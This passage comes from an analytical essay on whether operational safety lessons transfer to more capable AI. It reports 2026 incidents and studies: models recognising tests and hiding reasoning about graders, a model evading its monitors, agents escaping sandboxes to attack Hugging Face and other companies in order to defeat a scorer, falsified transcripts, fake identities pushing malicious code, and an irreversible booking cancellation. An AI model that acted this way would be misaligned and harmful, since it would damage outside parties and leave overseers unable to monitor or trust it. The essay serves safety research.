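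More metagaming didn't make the model behave consistently better. The rate of misaligned actions ended this part of the training about where it began. Later training, up to the released version of o3, had very different effects in different tests:

- When OpenAI gave the model a coding task it couldn't complete, to see whether it would lie about the result, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of attempts.
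- In a test where high scores would supposedly block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.
- In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent.

OpenAI says the apparent success in the last result may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. When OpenAI published the study, it was still working on a way to tell which had happened. Wentworth's argument leads one to expect this difficulty, which arose here in a model far below superhuman ability.

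*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's reading of the transcripts. OpenAI itself says that the reasons for the model's misaligned actions can't be read directly from its reasoning. Metagaming was also rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents.

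*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. Twelve models judged whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test, as 413 did, or from real use, as 333 did. The score is roughly the chance that a model will rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.87 at Google, from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic. The Anthropic comparison starts with a small model and ends with a large one, so part of that rise may be due to size.

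These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often models consider, without being asked, whether they are being tested, or whether their behavior then changes. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their method may miss some of a model's ability, because a set of questions that suits one model can work badly for another.

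Six of the models also mistook real coding conversations for tests about half the time. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore behave well in much of its real work too. But this protection would shrink as models got better at telling tests from real work.

Evidence from open models suggests that the ability to recognize tests doesn't simply follow from size. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best open model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Scores rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, so that model would need to be roughly 30 times as large to match people through size alone. Training models to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) likewise found no simple rule linking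 awareness to size within model families. Developers may therefore have some influence over how quickly test recognition grows, because it depends partly on training.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its silence isn't very reassuring. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that all six open models they studied had an internal signal that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers did. The signal may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and ordinary conversation, rather than a belief that the model is being tested. Still, strengthening the signal made several models mention testing more often, so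 it has some effect on what they say.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Operators can also watch a model's written reasoning while it does real work, hoping to catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that this has become harder. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

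According to Forkast, OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its own written reasoning rose within one generation, from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. The Stack quotes OpenAI's more detailed safety report as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use that reasoning.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is evidence of better alignment if the monitors were equally able to recognise misbehaviour by both models. But if they caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40 per cent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour.

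These percentages are invented, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra has improved. It ran separate alignment tests, and its monitors cover the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The evasion occurred largely in tests where OpenAI had told the model to evade. So it is reasonable to believe that Astra behaves better, but the fall in flags is weaker evidence of this than if monitoring had stayed equally good. OpenAI says the results show a need for ways to audit alignment without relying on reading a model's reasoning.

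A developer can also lose visibility through a design choice. Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing any text. Fortune (2026) spoke to several safety experts who were alarmed by this. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

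If the experts are right, a company could make many of its monitoring lessons obsolete by adopting a more efficient design, even if its models were not deceptive. But companies could also agree to avoid such designs, so whether these lessons transfer depends partly on what developers decide, and competition will affect that decision.

Monitoring can also rely more on actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, warn that capable agents may detect monitoring and change their behaviour. They propose a separate monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, then reports to people by a different route. The monitor wouldn't query the agent, change its inputs or write to any storage the agent could reach. This design should remain useful for longer than one that depends on readable reasoning, because a system has to act somewhere to cause harm.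 But a superhuman agent could still assume that someone was watching, and the people receiving the reports would have to recognise a harmful action.

### Seeing a danger without recognising it

People can fail to recognize a problem even when they see evidence of it. Lu and Bengio note that some OpenAI staff saw early signs of the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face but didn't grasp their significance.

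Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works as promised, and the plans spread around the world, but nobody thought to ask whether people could easily turn the design into a bomb. The AI would have answered truthfully if asked, and every test showed a working generator, so neither honesty nor successful testing prevented the disaster. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use, much longer than any developer would spend on a staged release.

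These examples don't require a deceptive system, so they would remain a problem even if developers solved scheming. They also give less reason for despair than scheming does, because people did eventually discover the effects of lead and act on them. The argument is stronger where the first clear sign is a catastrophe, or where the harm weakens people's ability to respond.

Ordinary work with AI can also make recognition harder. Carlucci and colleagues note that a reviewer often reads an agent's explanation together with its code, and so tends to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Even careful reviewers with plenty of time can do this. As agents write more of a company's tests and documentation, people also come to judge new work against what agents wrote earlier. A company could reduce these effects by having some reviewers read the code before the explanation,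 and by keeping its safety tests independent of the model they assess.

A model's own language can also become unfamiliar. During training, o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it. OpenAI found these terms only through extensive manual review. A monitor that looked for familiar words would have missed them, even though they appeared in the model's written reasoning.

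### What a clean record is worth

All this affects how reassured people should be by a model that has caused no serious trouble. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer then watches it for several months and sees nothing wrong. If a safe model always has a clean record, the new probability of danger is:

P(dangerous, given a clean record) = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

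Here *p* is the original probability of danger, and *s* is the chance that a dangerous model would have shown it during those months. The clean record lowers the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent if *s* is 90 per cent, but only to about 17 per cent if *s* is 20 per cent.

The developer sees the same record in both cases. If the developer assumes that danger would show 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 20 per cent, it will underestimate the risk about sevenfold. Widening access as a result would be negative transfer. If models get better at recognising tests, or their reasoning becomes less readable, *s* could fall from one generation to the next without changing the record.

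A longer record helps if each period gives an independent chance of detection. With *s* at 20 per cent, ten clean periods would then reduce the probability of danger to about 2.6 per cent. But if a dangerous model avoids detection by recognising the developer's tests, it will probably recognise later tests too, and the probability of danger could stay close to 17 per cent however many it passes. A different kind of check would then provide more evidence than another thousand sessions of the same kind.

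Barak expects bad tendencies to appear early and in many copies, which would make *s* high for a long record across several models. Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about a danger that appears only when a system is able to take over. For that danger, *s* is zero in every earlier period, so even a perfect record leaves the probability at 20 per cent.

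## What the incidents of 2026 show about transfer

By the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organisations, and agents under test by the British government had taken potentially harmful action against real people. None of these agents came close to being superhuman, so the incidents can't show how safeguards would fare against a system that could defeat its operators. But they test the gradualists' premise that a fix will keep working for at least one more step up in capability, and they show how well lessons spread within and between companies.

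### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and relied on sandboxes to contain them. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another through a software service that their sandboxes shared and set up a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimates that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

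Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would examine their records and reject those answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to evade.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on this investigation. They focused on 7 to 13 July and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not aim to verify OpenAI's account, so most of what is known about the weeks before and after comes from the company.

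Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Dubach, a blogger who has summarised Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

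OpenAI didn't know either. As a Hugging Face customer, it got in touch the next day to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July they found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced. That was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems and a week after Hugging Face shut them out. Also on 20 July, OpenAI published its account of what it had learned from its long-horizon model.

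### Earlier warnings and a repair that failed

OpenAI could have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble, and OpenAI gives the dates in its 26 August technical report.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents and saw them using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

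A week later, the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, removed the credentials the agents had shared, blocked the routes they knew about and told the service's maker about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had internet access and a new message board.

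This repair failed within about two days, on tests of the same kind. OpenAI had closed particular routes without changing what led the agents to look for them. It later found that the model mainly responsible for the attack had been trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. During one training run that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and their unauthorised communication became more serious, and some of this behaviour earned rewards. Rebuilding the service deleted the old messages, but the model kept whatever it had learned. This is a clear example of the symptom-patching that Zvi Mowshowitz criticised developers for.

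On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found code and key material that the agents in the earlier attack had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Some successful attacks are therefore likely to carry over to the next model, as operators hope their lessons will.

### Monitors that were running elsewhere

OpenAI already had monitoring that might have prevented the attack. It had built a trajectory-level monitor after the long-horizon episode, and it monitored models' written reasoning in many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's reasoning monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before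 the breach.

This makes the attack primarily a failure of coverage. Nobody had pointed the monitor at the agents' plans, so the attack did not show whether it would have caught them. The attack is therefore weaker evidence than its scale suggests about whether monitoring lessons transfer to a more capable model.

However, the estimate applies to a system that OpenAI had revised and expanded after the attack, using some techniques developed with hindsight. The July version might have done worse. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The responders on 27 June already knew that agents were communicating through a service meant for something else, but the run continued.

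Other safeguards that OpenAI used for its customers were missing too. When it later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had a reason to leave out some protections, since the tests couldn't measure how well a model hacks if it refused to. It had less reason to leave out a monitor that only alerts people, since that wouldn't have spoiled the measurement.

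People at OpenAI already knew from the long-horizon model that persistence can lead to sandbox escapes, a lesson that should have applied even without new tools. But this knowledge didn't change how the company ran the ExploitGym test. OpenAI gave the agents very large amounts of time to reason and included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

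Anthropic had a similar gap. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company describes a large effort that spring to strengthen its security and monitor its internal agents, but concedes that "what this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Another failure of coverage was that the classifier never ran on Anthropic's contractor system, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Lu and Bengio also count inadequate monitoring among the failures in the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK government cases.

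These failures of coverage look solvable for current models, because developers can extend a working monitor to more systems much more easily than they can invent one. But the failures aren't reassuring, because each company didn't monitor a place where models were at their most dangerous, with their usual safeguards off and instructions to attack something.

### Breaches that nobody had noticed

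OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three breaches among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that test environments from a partner, Irregular, had an internet connection that neither company knew about. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access and should retrieve a secret from another machine.

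In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into another company.

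The earliest of these breaches dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the breaches. That seems a fair inference, because Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure, however, led Anthropic to uncover its own failure within three days, a better result than OpenAI's internal team achieved by noticing the message board in May.

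Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. The set contained a fourth breach, committed in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

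All four breaches happened in tests from the same partner, after a misconfiguration left the internet connection open. If Anthropic had noticed the first one in January, it could probably have prevented the other three. The company had no lesson to carry over to Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, because it didn't know anything had gone wrong.

### A diagnosis that changed

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation, and the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

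By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. When it restarted the newest model from various points in its transcript, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

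Anthropic now describes two problems in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The change in diagnosis matters for transfer. A developer that accepted the earlier diagnosis could have closed the internet connection and considered the problem solved, but the next model would have had the same tendencies in its next test.

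Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident to see whether newer models had improved. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. This drop shows partial transfer at best. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause, although more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Mythos 5 was also an outlier, so a successor might have scored better even without a fix.

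A rate of 30 per cent is still high for tests that companies run thousands of times. If runs are independent, ten of them have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one severely harmful action. But the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might not act the same way on the real internet.

Anthropic also checked which monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But one set that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. So these monitors shared a weakness with the model they were checking, even though the model never tried to deceive them.

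### Pauses and repairs

Both companies stopped some of their work. By 25 July, OpenAI had halted all training and use of the model that led the attack, though on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the breaches. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks and had resumed most of this work by the end of August.

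The repairs address the causes each company had identified. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every training run and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and specifying who may halt a run and who may approve its restart.

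Anthropic asks its testing partners to check every sandbox before use, monitor runs live and confirm that each task can be solved. It also asks them to instruct the model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet. The advice about impossible tasks is probably a response to the OpenAI attack, and Anthropic credits OpenAI's disclosure with showing that it needed to strengthen its own sandboxes too.

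Anthropic has some evidence that, across companies, rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to cause harm in other settings, and that developers can reduce this danger by fixing the training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested went as far.

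Anthropic had tried to do this before the summer. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training. People similarly dismissed OpenAI's alert on 27 June as unimportant.

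### A similar failure four days later

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident soon after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking safeguards off, took the other two.

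In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Lu and Bengio write that it invented identities to make the change seem independently supported, and kept pressing the maintainer after someone had identified the code as harmful. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

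The timing is some evidence against the idea that lessons spread quickly. OpenAI had disclosed its attack four days before AISI's incident began. Anthropic had identified the Mythos 5 breach the day before AISI's incident began, but didn't publish its findings until two days after the incident ended. Some lessons, such as sealing the sandbox better, wouldn't have applied because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. But clear limits on what the agents could target, and a monitor to enforce them, might have helped.

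AISI responded much faster than the companies, noticing within days what Anthropic had missed for months. This suggests that better practices were available at the time, but it is unclear whether they would work as well across a company running tens of thousands of agents.

Ordinary users have seen a mild version of the same behaviour. Lu and Bengio cite news reports about an Australian who asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places, and tested this by removing the person at the front. The user noticed at once and told the agent to reverse the change, but it couldn't. The stakes were tiny, but the case shows that an agent's action can be impossible to undo even when someone notices it immediately.

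### What a delay costs

While a failure goes unnoticed, developers keep building more capable models. If capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time is disputed, so the table uses both Anthropic's estimate of about four months for task length and the six months that Barak's figure implies. The measured doubling time also depends on which tasks testers choose and which years they measure.

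| Failure | Who recognised it | Delay | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | 9 days | 1.05 times | 1.03 times |
| Unauthorised internet access by OpenAI's agents | An OpenAI team saw it in late May, but the company grasped its importance only in July | About 55 days | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
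| Earliest breach in Anthropic's first disclosure | Anthropic, in a later review | About 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's breach in January | Anthropic, in a second review | About 7 months | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |

By this measure, OpenAI's nine days hardly matter, because a lesson from 11 July would almost certainly still have applied on 20 July. Anthropic's seven months are more worrying. By the time it learned about the January breach, it was building considerably more capable models.

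However, the measure leaves out the damage done during the delay. The agents did everything they did inside Hugging Face in about two days, so a nine-day delay was far too long, even though capability grew by only about 5 per cent in that time.

The events of 19 July show that much of the time taken to respond to an incident can be spent deciding what to do. OpenAI's security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI can now halt a model within 35 seconds, but that would have saved little of that time. Its new rules might have saved much more. Under them, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and allows another 30 for a decision. Meeting those limits would have stopped the tests by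 about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

Task length also does not measure how a model's tendencies change. OpenAI's agents had their unauthorised message board for several weeks of training, and some earned rewards for behaviour like this. A longer delay can therefore make a model more inclined to misbehave as well as more capable. Task length does not measure what agents can do together either. METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

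The smooth formula will also understate how outdated a lesson is if the company switches to a much stronger model before anyone notices the failure.

### Two readings of the same record

The incidents lend gradualists a good deal of support. The failures appeared in models that couldn't do irreparable harm, and people discovered them. The agents were mostly open about what they were doing. In their written reasoning, some of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part. Developers responded by pausing valuable work, sharing what they had found and making fixes that seem to have had some effect on later models. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", the kind of survivable failure Barak expects to come before anything worse.

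Sceptics can reply that these were basic lapses with systems far below superhuman level. Anthropic didn't know that its test machines were online. OpenAI's staff had an alert, traced it to the right agents and let them continue. If people miss a danger that the models describe in plain English, they are unlikely to catch one that a superhuman system has hidden. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

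The agents' openness also had limits. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, made while the agents were working out how to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, and that it saw little sign of agents trying to deceive human reviewers. But agents that learn to falsify records to fool a scorer have learned part of what they would need to fool a monitor.

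The incidents do not settle whether a good operating regime would contain a superhuman system, because in the worst cases no such regime was in place. They are better evidence of how well developers find and fix failures. Barak's argument depends on people noticing small failures and fixing their root causes before the next model arrives. In 2026 people often noticed failures late and sometimes got the first diagnosis or repair wrong. They usually did better on the second attempt, so this record is tolerable as long as second attempts are possible.

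The case for optimism is that most of these mistakes have known remedies. A company can list every place where its models run and check that the monitors are on, and it can require staff to stop a run when they don't understand an alert. These are institutional capacities, which depend little on any particular model. They require a developer to keep paying for people and computing power, and to keep accepting delays, after the embarrassment of a public incident has faded.

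## Whether operational work is neglected, and whether it would be done anyway

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic improved their monitoring within weeks. Someone deciding where to work or what to fund could conclude that the companies will now do operational safety work without being pushed. If so, extra effort would add little, even if every lesson transferred to superhuman systems.

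### The argument for giving operational work low priority

The full argument has three premises:

1. The worst risks come from superhuman systems.
2. Lessons from operating weaker systems don't reach superhuman ones.
3. Where such lessons are enough, commercial pressure will lead companies to learn them anyway.

The first two premises give a reason to expect little protection from operational work. The third applies if the second is wrong and lessons do transfer. In that case, companies will learn them for their own reasons, and an additional person still makes little difference.

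The third premise is independent of the other two. A gradualist who believes that lessons carry over could accept it, thinking that companies need no help to learn them. A sceptic could think that better monitoring wouldn't save anyone and still reject the premise, on the grounds that companies neglect even basic monitoring. The premise also depends on different evidence. The discovery that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor is evidence about whether monitoring lessons transfer, but not about whether OpenAI would have paid for monitors without outside pressure.

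John Wentworth defends the third premise in the comments under his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. A commenter asked why reinforcement learning from human feedback wouldn't be one of the techniques that succeed if trial and error works. Wentworth replied that it might be, but that safety researchers who work on it still wouldn't change the outcome, because companies find and fix faults in AI products whether or not alignment researchers take part. Customers complain, companies pay people to test their products, and engineers record and fix bugs. Engineers will often fix a fault by collecting examples and training it away, because that is one of the few easy methods they have.

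The commenter objected that alignment could be anywhere from easy to very hard. In the middle of that range, a technique might work only because researchers had studied it in advance, or researchers might find a failure early enough to invent something better. Wentworth accepted that he was making a substantive claim about the odds. He thinks trial and error will almost certainly fail to align AGI. If it can work, he thinks ordinary business will almost certainly do enough of it, because people are unlikely to succeed or fail by a small margin.

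The commenter answered that the middle cases might still be the best place to work, even if they made up 5 per cent of the possibilities rather than 50. Suppose trial and error fails whatever anyone does in 90 per cent of cases, companies do enough unaided in 5 per cent, and extra work decides the outcome in the remaining 5 per cent. An alternative aimed at the 90 per cent would have to succeed in about one case in 18 to do as much good. Wentworth may believe that some alternative would succeed that often, but his argument about commercial pressure doesn't show that one would.

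Wentworth also says that doing slightly more of what everybody already does is rarely the best use of effort, and that the problems that remain tend to be ones the usual approach handles badly. This seems right for work that really is plentiful. But his examples are mostly of people noticing faults in a product and fixing them. He doesn't discuss who watches a model during an internal test, or who has the authority to stop it.

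### Faults that customers never see

Commercial pressure works best on faults that cost the company money. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay thought that society already limits hidden problems because companies that become too dysfunctional lose their customers and close, their staff move to healthier companies, and the law deals with the worst cases. This is a reasonable account of failures that mainly hurt the company and its customers. It is less reassuring when the victim is an outsider, as Hugging Face was, or when the first serious failure is irreversible.

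In a later forum discussion, a commenter distinguished two kinds of trial and error. Developers can fix problems they see in production, or researchers can build test beds that bring out problems nobody has yet seen, for example by deliberately creating misaligned models to study. The second might succeed where the first fails, but companies have less commercial reason to do it because customers don't complain about problems that haven't appeared. Wentworth's view is compatible with such work, since his main complaint about human feedback is that it makes problems less visible.

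In its August account of its safety efforts, Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026 it accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. The company works hard to avoid this because it fears teaching a model to hide what it is really thinking. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in its training software. Customers could not have noticed the problem, and the model might even have seemed better behaved to them.

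At that time Anthropic was also producing training environments faster than it could check them. Its checks had grown from a few automated classifiers to a review of every environment, but people still had to judge each flagged case, and they couldn't keep up. Commercial pressure probably helped cause this shortage of human review, since a company that wants better models quickly also wants more environments.

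Companies may also fail to learn from the faults they do notice. OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 closed the routes its agents had used but did not remove the agents' reasons for looking for them. One forum commenter went further, claiming that AI firms keep releasing predictably unsafe systems and have no serious plans to change. That is too strong for companies that paused valuable training runs that year.

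### What Anthropic did with 150 engineers

The largest known shift of staff towards operational work supports both sides. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic didn't discover the breaches until late July, so the move wasn't a response to them.

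Anthropic's case gives Wentworth's premise some support. The company acted before any public embarrassment, and largely to protect itself. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and made unexpected behaviour on the company's machines easier to see. These measures protect against theft and also make it harder for a model to escape. A company acting out of self-interest can therefore put in place some of the safeguards that people worried about superhuman AI would want.

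However, if ordinary incentives had been supplying enough of this work, Anthropic wouldn't have needed an emergency effort that took precedence over research. The reassignment was temporary, and it didn't cover outside evaluations, which involved no paying customer. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

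After the breaches became known, Anthropic took about a month to build and deploy a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test. It could presumably have done so earlier. Companies will probably do the work that protects their products and property, and may leave the rest until something goes wrong. Extra effort would then get safeguards built sooner than companies would have built them. That is worth less than creating something nobody would have built, but it may still prevent an incident.

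In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says that many of its safety goals need large efforts coordinated across departments. An engineer can often fix a bug alone, but redirecting 150 colleagues takes someone senior who is willing to delay other work.

That person doesn't need to be an alignment researcher, and neither do the people who do the work. A recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, advertised roles building safeguards against dangerous misuse for people with strong machine learning backgrounds, with "No specific safety experience needed". If operational work is neglected, companies can do much to correct this by hiring ordinary engineers, without having to take people away from research on superintelligence.

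### Who works on what

That research may have very few people to spare. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, wrote that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, though people often assume that most of the AI safety community works on alignment. The exceptions they list are the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently. They class most other AI safety work as indirect, including capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy, and control (using models safely even if they are misaligned).

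If Nguyen and Barnett are right, someone who wants to do neglected work should look first at superintelligence. But they don't call the present balance of work a mistake, and they mention that neither of them works on alignment. They also accept that some work on current models, such as monitoring their written reasoning, might help with superintelligence.

One reply to *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment research, including those who study how training generalises, try to understand models' internal workings, or develop methods for supervising models on tasks that people find hard to judge. The commenter thought many of these techniques would remain important as systems became more powerful, and said that much of the investment in them comes from people who hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and then continue "building the plane as we fly it". Another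 reply gave the likely reason for leaving such work out, which is that the easiest improvements to current models often depend on the models being weak. The two counts differ mainly because the people who made them disagree about transfer.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that over 500 full-time staff "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by training them on their outputs. Its other estimates are much smaller. For eight of the nine theoretical approaches it lists, they total between 14 and 73 people.

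| Work | Who made the estimate | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Arb Research | Over 500 |
| Research on safeguards that run alongside a model in use | Arb Research | 100 or more |
| Research on monitoring written reasoning | Arb Research | 10 to 100 |
| Research on control | Arb Research | 5 to 50 |
| Eight theoretical approaches, added together | Arb Research | 14 to 73 |
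| Direct alignment research, broadly defined | A commenter on *PSA* | A few hundred people |

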